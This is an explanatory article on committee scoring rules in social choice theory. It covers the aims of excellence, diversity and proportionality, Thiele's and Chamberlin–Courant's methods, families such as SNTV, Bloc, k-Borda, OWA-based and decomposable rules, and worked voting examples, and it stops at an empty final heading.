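# Committee scoring rules: choosing a shortlist or a representative committee from ranked preferences

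## What is a committee election, and what makes a shortlist different?

A committee election is a vote that fills several places at once. Citizens hold one when they elect a parliament, and so do members of a university department when they choose which five of sixty job applicants to interview, though they don't usually call it an election. The options need not be people. An airline choosing films for a long flight and a city choosing sites for fire stations face the same formal problem. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, call the options "candidates" and the chosen set a "committee" in all these cases, and they usually call the subject multiwinner voting.

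Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2017) observe in *Multiwinner Voting* that electing a president, giving an award and choosing a meeting time all aim to find one option that as many people as possible rate as highly as possible. A rule that works very well for one of these tasks will therefore probably do well for the others. The purpose of the vote matters more when electing a committee, because a good rule for drawing up a shortlist would probably elect a badly unrepresentative parliament.

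### Voters, rankings and ties

The model has m candidates and n voters, and each voter ranks all the candidates from best to worst without ties. The collection of rankings is called a profile. The organisers fix the committee size k in advance, and a rule uses the profile and k to choose a committee, a set of exactly k candidates. Complete rankings are an idealisation, since no passenger has an opinion about every film an airline could license. A large related literature uses approval ballots, on which voters only mark the candidates they find acceptable.

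Requiring exactly k members also has a drawback. Suppose k is 2 and every voter ranks four candidates in the order a, b, c, d. The voters might well prefer a alone to a and b together, but the rule must fill the second seat. Some researchers allow smaller committees for this reason, and others allow larger ones. A fixed size suits a parliament whose constitution sets the number of seats, or an interview day with six slots.

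Rules can also produce ties. If two voters rank a first and two rank b first, a rule that elects the candidate with the most first places returns both {a} and {b} in the formal model. If a tie comes up partway through a rule with several steps, the usual convention is to return every committee that could result from breaking the ties in some way. A real election then needs another method, such as drawing lots, to pick one of them.

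### Points for positions

The simplest way to use a ranking is to attach points to its positions. A single-winner scoring function is a list of numbers s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₘ, with s₁ greater than sₘ. A candidate in position i of a voter's ranking receives sᵢ points from that voter, and the candidate with the most points over all voters wins. Three such lists come up constantly:

- Plurality gives one point for first place and nothing for any other.
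- t-approval gives one point for each of the top t places, so 1-approval is plurality.
- Borda gives m − i points for place i: m − 1 for first place, one fewer for each step down, and zero for last. Formula 1 and the Eurovision Song Contest use schemes close to it.

An example with ten voters and three candidates is enough to show how the three differ. Three voters rank the candidates a > b > c, two rank them a > c > b, one ranks them b > c > a, and four rank them c > b > a.

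| Points for 1st, 2nd, 3rd place | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 1 | 4 | a |
| 2-approval (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 8 | 7 | b |
| Borda (2, 1, 0) | 10 | 9 | 11 | c |

Half the voters rank a first and the other half rank a last, but plurality ignores the last-place rankings. Very few voters rank b first, but only two rank b last. Candidate c benefits under Borda because it does fairly well on both first and last places.

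To choose a committee of two, one can take the two candidates with the highest scores in each row of the table, which gives {a, c} under plurality and Borda and {b, c} under 2-approval. This treats the committee as a list of individually good candidates. Whether that is appropriate depends on what the committee is for.

### Finalists, films and parliaments

Faliszewski and colleagues distinguish three main aims in the 2017 survey. One is individual excellence, where the voters act as judges and want the best candidates to go forward to a closer examination. Somebody, perhaps a different group using different criteria, will then choose one of them. Interview shortlists and competition finalists are examples. "Excellence" means only that the voters think highly of a candidate, and doesn't assume that an objectively correct ranking exists.

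Another aim is diversity. If a city can afford only one fire station, the centre is the best place for it, because the average drive is shortest from there. A second and third station may belong elsewhere, because the city wants every address to be near some station, just as the airline wants every passenger to find something worth watching. Candidates can no longer be judged separately, because the value of a site depends on where the other stations are.

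The third aim is proportional representation, and the standard example is a parliament. Each of the k members should represent about n/k of the n voters, whether those voters live in one district or share a view. This aim can conflict with diversity. With 100 voters and five seats, each member represents about 20 people, so a group of five who share a view is too small to be entitled to a seat. A committee meant to cover as many opinions as possible might well include that view.

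The aims conflict most plainly when two candidates are nearly identical. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2014) write in *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* that a shortlist should typically include both or neither, whereas a selection of films should include at most one. For example, suppose two nearly identical candidates, x and x′, and a third, y, compete for k = 2 places. Seven voters rank them x, x′, y, and three rank them y, x, x′. The Borda scores are 17 for x, 7 for x′ and 6 for y.

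If these are job applicants, picking the two highest scorers gives {x, x′}, which seems right. Seven of the ten judges place both above y, and interviews may show which of the two is stronger. If they are films, x′ wastes a slot, because the seven passengers who like x will watch x. Replacing x′ with y would give the other three their favourite instead of their second choice. If we count only each passenger's Borda points for their best available film, {x, x′} scores 17 and {x, y} scores 20.

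A shortlist should include both of two similar candidates or neither, but simple scoring does not guarantee this. If one voter moves from the larger group to the smaller, making the split six to four, y has 8 Borda points and x′ has 6. The top two are then x and y, so x is selected without its near-double x′, even though the method judges each candidate individually. Faliszewski and colleagues allow for such cases at the boundary of the list. They also note that a real hiring committee may need some diversity among the people it interviews, so that minorities do not suffer discrimination, and would then want a rule that balances the two aims.

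Whether a parliament should contain two members with the same opinions depends on how many voters share those opinions, unlike in the film and applicant examples. A party with 80 per cent of the vote should get about 80 per cent of the seats, and it will fill them with people who agree on most things.

This classification of purposes is still common. *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (2025) lists excellence, diversity and proportionality as the three most commonly studied objectives. Excellence and diversity are measured numerically. On approval ballots, excellence is the total number of approvals the members receive, and diversity is the number of voters who approve at least one member. Proportionality is usually a condition that a committee either meets or fails. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025), a data-driven comparison, groups voting rules under the same three headings but describes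 the grouping as subjective. It places the rule that elects the k candidates with the most first places under both excellence and diversity, and the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which scores a committee by each voter's favourite member, under both diversity and proportionality.

The three headings do not cover every purpose. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, consider committees that bind everyone. Guests at a buffet can ignore the dishes they dislike, but when a department adopts ten binding guidelines for supervising doctoral students, every member has to live with all ten. A group may then care more about keeping bad guidelines out than about getting its favourites in. Aziz and colleagues therefore give each group of voters a power of veto in proportion to its size. In one of their examples, with five candidates and two seats,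 a strict majority ranks y₁ and y₂ above x₁ and x₂, and their condition requires that at least one of x₁ and x₂ stay off the committee. A shortlist is closer to the buffet, because an unwelcome finalist takes up an interview slot but commits nobody to an appointment.

### From Thiele to committee scoring rules

The idea that the right rule depends on the committee's purpose is more than a century old. Under the block vote, each voter names as many candidates as there are seats, and the candidates with the most votes win. When parties began to organise in late nineteenth-century Sweden, the largest party tended to win every seat under this rule. *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (Janson, 2016) describes two remedies. Edvard Phragmén published one in 1894, and the Dane Thorvald Thiele published the other in 1895.

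Thiele assumed that a voter's satisfaction is f(j) when j of the candidates on their ballot are elected, and proposed electing the committee that maximizes total satisfaction. The choice of f depends on the committee's purpose. For a governing body, Thiele considered each additional member as important as the first, so f(j) = j. This is the "strong" method. For a committee investigating a question, Thiele saw no point in electing several members with the same opinion, so f(j) = 1 for every j ≥ 1. This is the "weak" method. For representatives of a society, Thiele used f(j) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j, so each additional member adds less satisfaction than the one before.

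For example, in an election with 100 voters and five seats, 80 voters might name the five candidates of one party and 20 the five candidates of another.

| Seats (larger party – smaller party) | Strong | Weak | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 – 0 | **400** | 80 | 182.7 |
| 4 – 1 | 340 | **100** | **186.7** |
| 3 – 2 | 280 | **100** | 176.7 |

The strong method gives the larger party every seat. Under the weak method, all committees with at least one member from each party tie. The proportional weights give the larger party four seats and the smaller party one. The governing body in Thiele's account is not a shortlist, but f(j) = j selects its members as an excellence-based rule would, by adding up each candidate's support and taking the top k.

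According to Janson, a later writer named Tenow objected that Thiele seems to have judged the methods by their results and then picked the satisfaction function that produced those results. Thiele also knew that comparing every possible committee could be impractical, since there are 30,045,015 ways to choose 10 members from 30 candidates. He suggested adding or eliminating candidates one at a time instead. Sweden used a version of the adding method from 1909 to 1922.

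Voters did not rank candidates on Thiele's ballots. In *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, Chamberlin and Courant (1983) proposed the best-known early rule that uses rankings to score whole committees. They argued that proportional representation is about who takes part in deliberation as well as what a body decides. Their variant of the Borda rule treats the committee member a voter ranks highest as that voter's representative. It selects the committee that maximizes the total Borda points voters give their representatives, which they call a maximally representative body. They offered the rule as a form of proportional representation, but it does not consider how many voters each member represents, and Faliszewski and colleagues now classify it under diversity.

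Before the 1990s, theorists mostly studied choice functions that return a set of winners of no fixed size. Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues (2018), in *Committee Scoring Rules*, trace the axiomatic study of multiwinner rules to Debord and to Felsenthal and Maoz, but add that systematic work had begun only shortly before they wrote. Felsenthal and Maoz compared the normative properties of four multiwinner procedures in 1992. Debord's *An axiomatic characterization of Borda's k-choice function* (1992) showed that only the rule electing the k candidates with the highest Borda scores satisfies a certain short set of properties, building on a similar result that Young proved for a single winner in 1974. Gassi and Steffen (2024), in *Multi-winner rules analogous to the Plurality rule*, recommend this approach. They adapt the properties that characterize a single-winner rule to committees, rather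 than rewriting the rule's definition, and then ask which committee rules have them. For plurality, they find a whole class of such rules.

Edith Elkind, Piotr Faliszewski, Piotr Skowron and Arkadii Slinko introduced the name "committee scoring rules" in a 2014 conference paper comparing ten multiwinner rules, and published a fuller journal version in 2017. They noticed that several rules with quite different reputations, including Chamberlin and Courant's, share the same structure. Each voter gives every committee a number of points that depends only on the positions of its members in that voter's ranking, and the committee with the highest total wins.

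### Axioms as tests of fitness

Much of the work on these rules uses axioms, which in this literature are precisely stated properties that a rule either has or lacks, such as treating all voters alike. An axiom in this sense need not be self-evident, or even desirable. Elkind and colleagues say that they use the word "quite freely", and that one needs a specific application in mind to judge whether a property is desirable.

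For a shortlist, it is nearly essential that raising k by one never removes a candidate already chosen. An applicant who makes a list of five, then loses the place because the department has found time for a sixth interview, has good reason to complain. A city choosing sites for fire stations has no such reason to want this property. A single station belongs in the centre, but two may serve the city better on its eastern and western sides.

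## How does a committee scoring rule turn rankings into a committee?

A points list for electing one winner needs one number for each of the m places in a ranking. A committee takes up k places in every ranking, so a committee scoring rule needs a number for each possible set of k places.

### Committee positions and dominance

A committee's position in a voter's ranking is the list of its members' ranks in increasing order. For example, if a voter ranks five candidates in the order a, c, d, e, b, the committee {b, c} has committee position (2, 5), because c is second and b is fifth. The position doesn't record which member holds which rank, so the rule cannot favour a candidate by name.

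For committees of k members chosen from m candidates, there are "m choose k" committee positions, the same as the number of committees (Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2018, *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules*). Choosing two of five candidates gives ten positions, from (1, 2) to (4, 5). Choosing five of sixty job applicants gives 5,461,512.

One committee position dominates another if its best rank is at least as good as the other's best, its second best at least as good as the other's second best, and so on. For example, (1, 3) dominates (2, 3) and (2, 5). Equivalently, the voter can pair the members of one committee with those of the other so that no member of the dominating committee ranks below their partner.

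Dominance does not settle every comparison. Neither (1, 5) nor (2, 3) dominates the other, since (1, 5) has the better first member and (2, 3) has the better second member. A passenger who will watch only one film would choose (1, 5), while someone who has to work with both members might well choose (2, 3).

A committee scoring function f gives each committee position a number of points, f(i₁, …, iₖ), which is zero or more. The only other condition is that a position never gets fewer points than one it dominates. Equal points are allowed. The total score of a committee S is

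score(S) = sum over all voters v of f(position of S in v's ranking).

The rule elects the committee with the highest total, or returns several if they tie. Skowron and colleagues use the same totals to rank all the committees from best to worst.

Strictly, a rule consists of many scoring functions, one for each combination of m and k. The definition doesn't require the function for six seats to resemble the function for five.

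### Five scoring functions

The five rules in the table below use t-approval and Borda points. A candidate at rank i gets α_t(i) t-approval points and β(i) = m − i Borda points.

| Rule | f(i₁, …, iₖ) | Points a voter gives a committee |
|---|---|---|
| SNTV | α₁(i₁) | 1 if it contains the voter's first choice |
| Bloc | αₖ(i₁) + αₖ(i₂) + … + αₖ(iₖ) | the number of members in the voter's top k |
| k-Borda | β(i₁) + β(i₂) + … + β(iₖ) | the members' Borda points added together |
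| Chamberlin–Courant | β(i₁) | the Borda points of the best-ranked member |
| Top-t proportional approval | α_t(i₁) + ½α_t(i₂) + … + (1/k)α_t(iₖ) | 1 for one member in the top t, 1½ for two, and so on |

SNTV depends only on i₁ because only the voter's highest-ranked committee member can be in first place. Top-t proportional approval treats each voter's top t candidates as approved, then applies Thiele's proportional weights.

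Faliszewski and colleagues explain several of these formulas with a shop that has room to display k T-shirts. Every customer has ranked all the designs, and the shop wants to sell as many shirts as possible, so a committee's score is the number of shirts the shop can expect to sell by displaying it. If customers buy only their overall favourite, each buys α₁(i₁) shirts, and the shop should use SNTV. If they buy every displayed shirt that is in their top k, it should use Bloc. If they buy the best displayed shirt for certain, the second best with probability 1/2 and the third best with probability 1/3, provided each is in their top t, then expected sales follow the proportional approval formula.

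Few of these rules are used in national politics. Puerto Rico uses SNTV in parliamentary elections, and many countries use Bloc in local ones. Boratyn and Stolicki (2026) report in *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules* that the only multiwinner methods based on rankings used in national political elections are SNTV, the single transferable vote (STV) and, in a few marginal cases, k-Borda.

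### One profile, five rules

In the following example, twelve voters choose two of five candidates:

- 5 voters rank them a, c, d, e, b.
- 4 voters rank them b, c, d, e, a.
- 3 voters rank them d, e, c, b, a.

For SNTV, Bloc and k-Borda it is enough to score the candidates one by one and take the top two.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First places (SNTV) | **5** | **4** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
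| Places in the top two (Bloc) | **5** | 4 | **9** | 3 | 3 |
| Borda points (k-Borda) | 20 | 19 | **33** | **30** | 18 |

Candidate c, for instance, gets 3 Borda points from each of the first nine voters and 2 from each of the last three, for a total of 27 + 6 = 33. SNTV elects {a, b}, Bloc elects {a, c} and k-Borda elects {c, d}.

The other two rules require comparing whole committees. The next table gives the position of each of the ten committees in the three rankings and its total under every rule.

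| Committee | 5 voters | 4 voters | 3 voters | SNTV | Bloc | k-Borda | Chamberlin–Courant | Top-2 proportional approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | (4, 5) | **9** | 9 | 39 | 39 | 9 |
| {a, c} | (1, 2) | (2, 5) | (3, 5) | 5 | **14** | 53 | 38 | 11.5 |
| {a, d} | (1, 3) | (3, 5) | (1, 5) | 8 | 8 | 50 | **40** | 8 |
| {a, e} | (1, 4) | (4, 5) | (2, 5) | 5 | 8 | 38 | 33 | 8 |
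| {b, c} | (2, 5) | (1, 2) | (3, 4) | 4 | 13 | 52 | 37 | 11 |
| {b, d} | (3, 5) | (1, 3) | (1, 4) | 7 | 7 | 49 | 38 | 7 |
| {b, e} | (4, 5) | (1, 4) | (2, 4) | 4 | 7 | 37 | 30 | 7 |
| {c, d} | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (1, 3) | 3 | 12 | **63** | 39 | **12** |
| {c, e} | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 3) | 0 | 12 | 51 | 36 | **12** |
| {d, e} | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (1, 2) | 3 | 6 | 48 | 30 | 4.5 |

For example, the committee {a, d} is in position (1, 3) for five voters, (3, 5) for four and (1, 5) for three. Chamberlin–Courant counts only each voter's highest-ranked member, so the total is 5 × 4 + 4 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 40. Under top-2 proportional approval, {a, c} gets 1.5 points from each of the five voters who rank both members in their top two, 1 point from each of the four who rank only c there, and nothing from the rest. Its total is 7.5 + 4 = 11.5.

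SNTV counts only first places, so c scores zero even though nine of the twelve voters rank c second. Bloc also counts second places, so c wins one seat with nine points and a wins the other with five. Neither of the last three voters' top two candidates is elected.

Candidate d wins a seat under k-Borda because nine voters rank d third. Borda gives 2 points for each third place, which accounts for 18 of d's 30 points, while Bloc gives none when k is 2.

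The Chamberlin–Courant rule leaves out c, who has the highest Borda score. With {a, d}, eight voters have their first choice on the committee and the other four have their third, for a total of 40. With {c, d}, three voters have their first choice and nine have their second, for a total of 39.

Unlike Bloc, top-2 proportional approval gives only half a point for a voter's second approved member. Five voters have both a and c in their top two, so the score of the Bloc winner {a, c} falls from 14 to 11.5. No voter has both c and d in their top two, so {c, d} still scores 12 and now beats {a, c}.

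The committees {c, d} and {c, e} tie even though all twelve voters rank d above e. The position of {c, d} dominates that of {c, e} in every ranking, so no committee scoring rule can give {c, e} a higher score. But the definition allows ties, and this one arises because top-2 proportional approval does not distinguish first place from second, or third from fourth. With t = 3 instead of 2, every voter has both c and d in the top three, and {c, d} wins alone with 18 points.

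### When two scoring functions give the same rule

Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every score, changes no result. For example, Boratyn and Stolicki divide Borda points by m − 1 so that they run from 0 to 1, and their k-Borda elects the same committees as the version above. Faliszewski and colleagues prove the converse, that if scoring functions f and g define the same rule, then for each m and k there are constants a and b such that f = a·g + b for every committee position.

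Two scoring functions can therefore put committee positions in the same order and still elect different committees. Suppose the Chamberlin–Courant rule used squared Borda points, 16, 9, 4, 1 and 0, instead of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A better representative would still earn more points, but {a, b} would win the election above with 5 × 16 + 4 × 16 + 3 × 1 = 147, ahead of {a, d} with 144. The gaps between scores matter because the rule adds points across voters.

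The proof uses these gaps. With ordinary Borda points, one voter whose representative moves from second to first place adds 1 point, and two voters whose representatives move from fourth to third add a total of 2. With squared points, the gains are 7 and 6. So if an election requires choosing between the one voter's gain and the other two voters' gains, the winning committee will differ under the two functions.

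If two scoring functions f and g still differ after one is rescaled to match the other on the best and worst committee positions, then f drops by less than g at one step down the scale and by more at another. Choosing suitable numbers of voters for the two steps gives an election in which one of two committees scores higher under f and the other scores higher under g. Faliszewski and colleagues then add ballots that contribute equally to both committees' scores and make every other committee lose.

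The result also shows how large the class is. Choosing the zero and unit fixes two of the "m choose k" numbers, and the rest can vary, subject to dominance. Xia (2025), in *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting*, reaches nearly the same count using the Natarajan dimension, a machine-learning measure of how many example elections a program needs to learn an unknown rule from the class. The dimension lies between "m choose k" minus 2 and "m choose k" minus 1, although Xia's definition of the class leaves out the dominance condition. For a committee of five chosen from sixty applicants, the dimension is about 5.46 million. If the points for each rank are known and only the k weights on a voter's best member, second-best member and so on are unknown, it is between k − 2 and k − 1, which is 3 or 4 for a committee of five.

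### Which committees can win, and which can tie

A rule satisfies nonimposition if every committee is the sole winner of some election. Faliszewski and colleagues show that every committee scoring rule does, unless its scoring function gives every position the same points. None of the five rules elected {b, e} above, but all of them elect it alone in the following election. Twenty-four voters rank b first, one for each possible order of the other four candidates. Another 24 do the same with e first.

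Among the voters who rank b first, all committees containing b have the same total, which is higher than that of any committee without b. The same holds for e in the other half, so only {b, e} gets the higher total in both halves. Under Chamberlin–Courant, {b, e} scores 192, a committee with one of the two scores 152, and a committee with neither scores 112.

In a single-winner election, any set of candidates can be exactly the set of tied winners under any scoring rule that doesn't give every place equal points. This is not always true of sets of committees. Under Bloc, if k is at least 2, two committees with no members in common can never be the only two winners.

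To see why, suppose {a, b} and {c, d} both win under Bloc. If a had more points than c, replacing c with a would improve {c, d}, so {c, d} could not have won. If c had more points than a, replacing a with c would improve {a, b}. So a and c must have equal points. The same argument applies to every other pair across the two committees, so all four candidates have equal points, and {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d} also win. If two disjoint committees of five tied for the win, at least 252 committees would win.

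The argument requires only that a committee's score be the sum of its members' scores, so it also applies to SNTV and k-Borda. Lackner and Skowron (2021), in *Axiomatic characterizations of consistent approval-based committee choice rules*, make it for approval ballots and for any two committees that differ in at least two members. Two committees that differ in only one member can be the only winners, and the uniqueness proof above relies on this.

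Rules that score members jointly may not have this limit. Lackner and Skowron show that for any two committees, some set of approval ballots makes those two the only winners under proportional approval voting. The same is true of the approval version of Chamberlin–Courant. Their construction also works for top-2 proportional approval. Suppose four voters have the top two candidates a and c, b and d, a and d, and b and c. Under Bloc, each candidate has two points, so all six committees tie. Under top-2 proportional approval, {a, b} and {c, d} score 4 because each has exactly one member in every voter's top two. The other four committees score only 3.5 because one voter has both members in their top two and another has neither.

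This matters when breaking a tie. Under Bloc, SNTV or k-Borda, candidates tie individually for the last seats, so drawing lots among them is enough. In the four-voter example under top-2 proportional approval, the draw has to be between the committees {a, b} and {c, d}, because drawing two names separately could produce a losing committee.

### Rules outside the class

Some well-known multiwinner rules, such as STV, use rankings but are not committee scoring rules. STV elects and eliminates candidates in rounds and transfers votes between them. Where a ballot goes next depends on who has already been elected or eliminated, which the other ballots help to decide, so a ranking doesn't give each committee a fixed number of points. Adding up points also guarantees that a committee that wins in two separate electorates wins when they merge, which STV does not guarantee.

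Monroe's rule resembles Chamberlin–Courant, but as *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) defines it, each committee member must represent 1/k of the voters. In the twelve-voter election, a and d would have to represent six voters each. Only five voters prefer a to d, so one of the other seven, who all rank a last, must be assigned to a. The best assignment lowers the total for {a, d} from 40 to 38. The reassigned voter contributes 0 points instead of 2 because of how the other voters voted. A committee scoring function cannot do this, because it calculates each voter's points from that voter's ranking alone.

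Another variant of Chamberlin–Courant judges each committee by its worst-off voter, using the lowest of the voters' scores instead of their sum. In the same election it returns {c, d} and {c, e}, since both give every voter a representative worth at least 3 points. The result would be the same if the first group had five million voters instead of five, even though only committees containing a would win if that group voted alone. This variant is therefore not a committee scoring rule, because under such a rule a large enough group always outweighs the rest, and {c, d} and {c, e} would eventually lose to a committee containing a as the first group grew.

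## What families of rules does the class contain?

A scoring function may have to cover millions of committee positions, so people define it by a formula, and the formulas fall into a few families. Faliszewski and colleagues arrange these families in a hierarchy, with broader families containing narrower ones. In their T-shirt shop example, each family corresponds to a different way customers might respond to the k shirts on display.

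In the formulas below, γ lists the points for ranks 1 to m, and a worse rank never gets more points than a better one. The committee is always smaller than the full set of candidates.

### Scoring each member separately

Under a weakly separable rule, a voter's points for a committee are the sum of the points for its members:

f(i₁, …, iₖ) = γ(i₁) + γ(i₂) + … + γ(iₖ).

The organisers can therefore score the candidates one by one and elect the top k. In the shop, this suits customers who decide whether to buy a shirt by where they rank it, regardless of what else is on display. SNTV, Bloc and k-Borda belong to this family.

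The points for a position may depend on the committee size k. Under Bloc, third place earns nothing when k is 2 and one point when k is 3. If the points stay the same for every k, as they do under SNTV and k-Borda, the rule is separable. This difference determines whether a longer shortlist always contains the shorter one.

### Counting only the best-ranked member

Under a representation-focused rule, only the voter's favourite committee member counts:

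f(i₁, …, iₖ) = γ(i₁).

Representation-focused rules score a committee by each voter's highest-ranked member, with a function γ that assigns points to that member's position in the voter's ranking. They suit a shop choosing which shirts to stock when each customer buys at most one, the best available. The Chamberlin–Courant rule uses Borda points for γ, and the other rules in the family use different points. An important one is k-approval Chamberlin–Courant, which gives a committee one point for each voter who has at least one member in their top k. It suits customers who buy a single shirt only if it is among their top k.

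SNTV also belongs here, since only a voter's best-ranked member can be in first place.

### Counting members in the top k

A top-k-counting rule depends only on how many members a voter ranks in the top k:

f(i₁, …, iₖ) = g(number of members in the top k).

The counting function g gives the number of shirts a customer buys, based on how many of the shirts on display are very good. It must not decrease as the number of very good shirts rises.

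| Rule | g(0), g(1), …, g(k) | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc | 0, 1, 2, …, k | buys every very good shirt |
| k-approval Chamberlin–Courant | 0, 1, 1, …, 1 | buys one very good shirt |
| Top-k proportional approval | 0, 1, 1½, 1⅚, … | buys the best very good shirt, the next with probability 1/2, and so on |
| Perfectionist | 0, 0, …, 0, 1 | buys one shirt, but only if every shirt on display is very good |

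In *Multiwinner Analogues of Plurality Rule*, Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues (2018) defined this family while looking for a committee version of plurality. They also introduced the Perfectionist rule, under which each voter gives one point to the committee made up of exactly their top k candidates and nothing to any other. The result is the same as a plurality vote in which each voter names their favourite of all possible committees.

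In one example, eight voters elect two of eight candidates. A top-k-counting rule here uses only the top two places on each ballot. Two voters have {a, f} in those places, and the other six have {c, e}, {d, e}, {b, c}, {e, g}, {b, d} and {f, h}, one voter each.

Six voters rank exactly one member of {e, f} in their top two. Two voters rank both members of {a, f} in their top two, and a third ranks one of them there. Suppose each voter gives a committee 1 point if one member is in their top two and x points if both are. Then {e, f} scores 6 and {a, f} scores 2x + 1, so {a, f} scores higher when x exceeds 2.5. Every other committee scores at most the larger of 5 and x + 3, which is never enough to win. So {e, f} wins under k-approval Chamberlin–Courant (x = 1), proportional approval (x = 1½) and Bloc (x = 2). The Perfectionist rule gives a point only when both members are in a voter's top two,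 so {a, f} wins with 2 points.

### Where the three families overlap

Weakly separable, representation-focused and top-k-counting rules have very little in common. If k is at least 2, and we leave aside rules that give every committee equal points, each pair of families shares exactly one rule:

- SNTV is the only rule that is both weakly separable and representation-focused.
- Bloc is the only rule that is both weakly separable and top-k-counting.
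- k-approval Chamberlin–Courant is the only rule that is both representation-focused and top-k-counting.

No rule belongs to all three families, since these three rules are different.

The proofs rely on the result that a rule determines its scoring function up to rescaling and an added constant. If a rule belongs to two families, it has a scoring function of each form. Rescaling a function or adding a constant does not change its form, so a single function must have both forms.

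When the committee size k is at least 2, SNTV is the only rule in both families. A rule in both families adds up separate points for each member, but the total depends only on the best-ranked member. If that member is in first place, moving another member from third place to seventh cannot change the total, so third and seventh place must earn equal points. The same argument applies to any two ranks below first, so only first place can earn more than the rest, and the rule is SNTV. When k is 1, there is no second member to move, and every single-winner scoring rule belongs to both families.

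If a scoring function adds up separate points for each member but depends only on how many members a voter ranks in the top k, the rule is Bloc. Replacing one top-k member with another top-k candidate doesn't change that number, so all top-k ranks must earn equal points. All ranks below the top k must earn equal points for the same reason. The function therefore gives one value to every top-k rank and a lower value to every other rank, as Bloc does.

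For k-approval Chamberlin–Courant, consider a ranking with every member except the best one at the very bottom. Moving the best member within the top k does not change how many members are there, so γ must be the same for all those ranks. It must also be the same for all the ranks below the top k that the best member can hold. A voter's points therefore depend only on whether the best member is in the top k.

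### Weighting members by their order

All three families belong to a larger one, the OWA-based rules. OWA stands for "ordered weighted average", a tool that Ronald Yager developed for decisions with several criteria. Here a voter scores every member with the same γ, then multiplies the points of the best member by λ₁, those of the second best by λ₂, and so on:

f(i₁, …, iₖ) = λ₁γ(i₁) + λ₂γ(i₂) + … + λₖγ(iₖ).

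The weights are nonnegative and need not add up to 1, so the result is not always an average. They represent how much the voter cares about each additional committee member. Weights of (1, 1, …, 1) give the weakly separable rules, and (1, 0, …, 0) give the representation-focused ones.

Top-k-counting rules fit this form with one point for each place in the top k and the steps of the counting function g as weights, so λ₁ = g(1) − g(0), λ₂ = g(2) − g(1), and so on. A voter with three committee members in their top k then contributes λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ = g(3) − g(0), as required. The Perfectionist rule therefore has weights (0, …, 0, 1). Weights of (1, …, 1, 2) give a variant of Bloc in which each voter gives a bonus point to a committee that matches their whole top k.

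The larger family also contains rules that belong to none of the three smaller ones. One example is top-3 proportional approval with two seats, where a voter gives a committee 1 point if one of its members is in the voter's top three and 1½ points if both are.

- It is not weakly separable. Moving a member from fifth place to second adds half a point if the other member is first, but a full point if the other member is fourth.
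- It is not representation-focused, because (1, 2) earns more than (1, 4) with the same best member.
- It is not top-k-counting, because (1, 3) earns more than (1, 4), although each has one member in the top two.

Rescaling the function cannot remove any of these differences, so no other scoring function for the rule could put it in one of the three families.

### A separate scale for each place

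OWA weights can make a voter's second-best committee member count for less than the best, but the same function γ scores both. So if moving from rank 100 to rank 101 lowers the best member's contribution to the committee's score, the same move must also lower the second-best member's contribution, unless that member has weight zero.

Some customers do not behave this way. Suppose the market offers 1,000 designs, and a customer calls the top 100 "good enough" and the top 10 "great". This customer buys two shirts if the shop displays two great ones. Otherwise they buy one shirt if it is at least good enough. The number of shirts sold is

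f(i₁, …, iₖ) = α₁₀₀(i₁) + α₁₀(i₂),

where α₁₀₀ and α₁₀ give one point to the top 100 and the top 10. The best shirt has to meet the lower standard and the second best the higher one.

Suppose an OWA-based rule could give the same results. Its scoring function would have to produce the same gains as this one, apart from a change of scale. We can test this by moving one shirt at a time and leaving the rest alone:

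- If the best shirt on display moves from rank 101 to rank 100, the customer buys one more. So λ₁ and γ(100) − γ(101) must both be positive.
- If the second-best shirt makes the same move while the best is at rank 1, the customer buys no more than before. So λ₂ times γ(100) − γ(101) must be zero, which means λ₂ is zero.
- If the second-best shirt moves from rank 11 to rank 10 while the best is at rank 1, the customer buys a second shirt. This is impossible if λ₂ is zero.

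The two-threshold rule is therefore not OWA-based. It does belong to a still larger family, the decomposable rules, which Faliszewski and colleagues introduced. These have a separate list of points for each place in the order of members:

f(i₁, …, iₖ) = γ₁(i₁) + γ₂(i₂) + … + γₖ(iₖ).

Here γ₁ applies to the best-ranked member, γ₂ to the second best, and so on. The lists can be unrelated. OWA-based rules are the special case where all the lists are multiples of a single list.

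Adding the SNTV and Perfectionist scores gives another decomposable rule that is not OWA-based. A voter gives a committee one point if it includes their first choice and another if it consists of their top k candidates. A committee that is no voter's top k gets only its SNTV score, so it can win only if it is also an SNTV winner.

### When members depend on one another

Decomposable rules are still a small part of the whole class. When five of sixty applicants are chosen, each of the five lists needs points for only 56 ranks, because the best member must rank between 1 and 56, the second best between 2 and 57, and so on. A decomposable rule therefore needs at most 280 numbers, compared with more than five million for the class as a whole.

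What decomposable rules lack is any interaction between members. The gain from moving the best member up one rank, when the order of the members stays the same, does not depend on where the others stand. Suppose the shop wants to maximise the number of happy customers instead of immediate sales, and a customer is happy with one great shirt or two that are good enough. The scoring function is then

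f(i₁, …, iₖ) = max(α₁₀(i₁), α₁₀₀(i₂)).

If the best shirt moves from rank 11 to rank 10 while the second best is at rank 500, an unhappy customer becomes happy and the score rises by 1. If the second best is at rank 50, the customer was already happy and the score stays the same. Under a decomposable rule, the score would rise by the same amount, γ₁(10) − γ₁(11), in both cases, so this rule is not decomposable. Faliszewski and colleagues call rules of this kind max-threshold rules.

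### Between k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant

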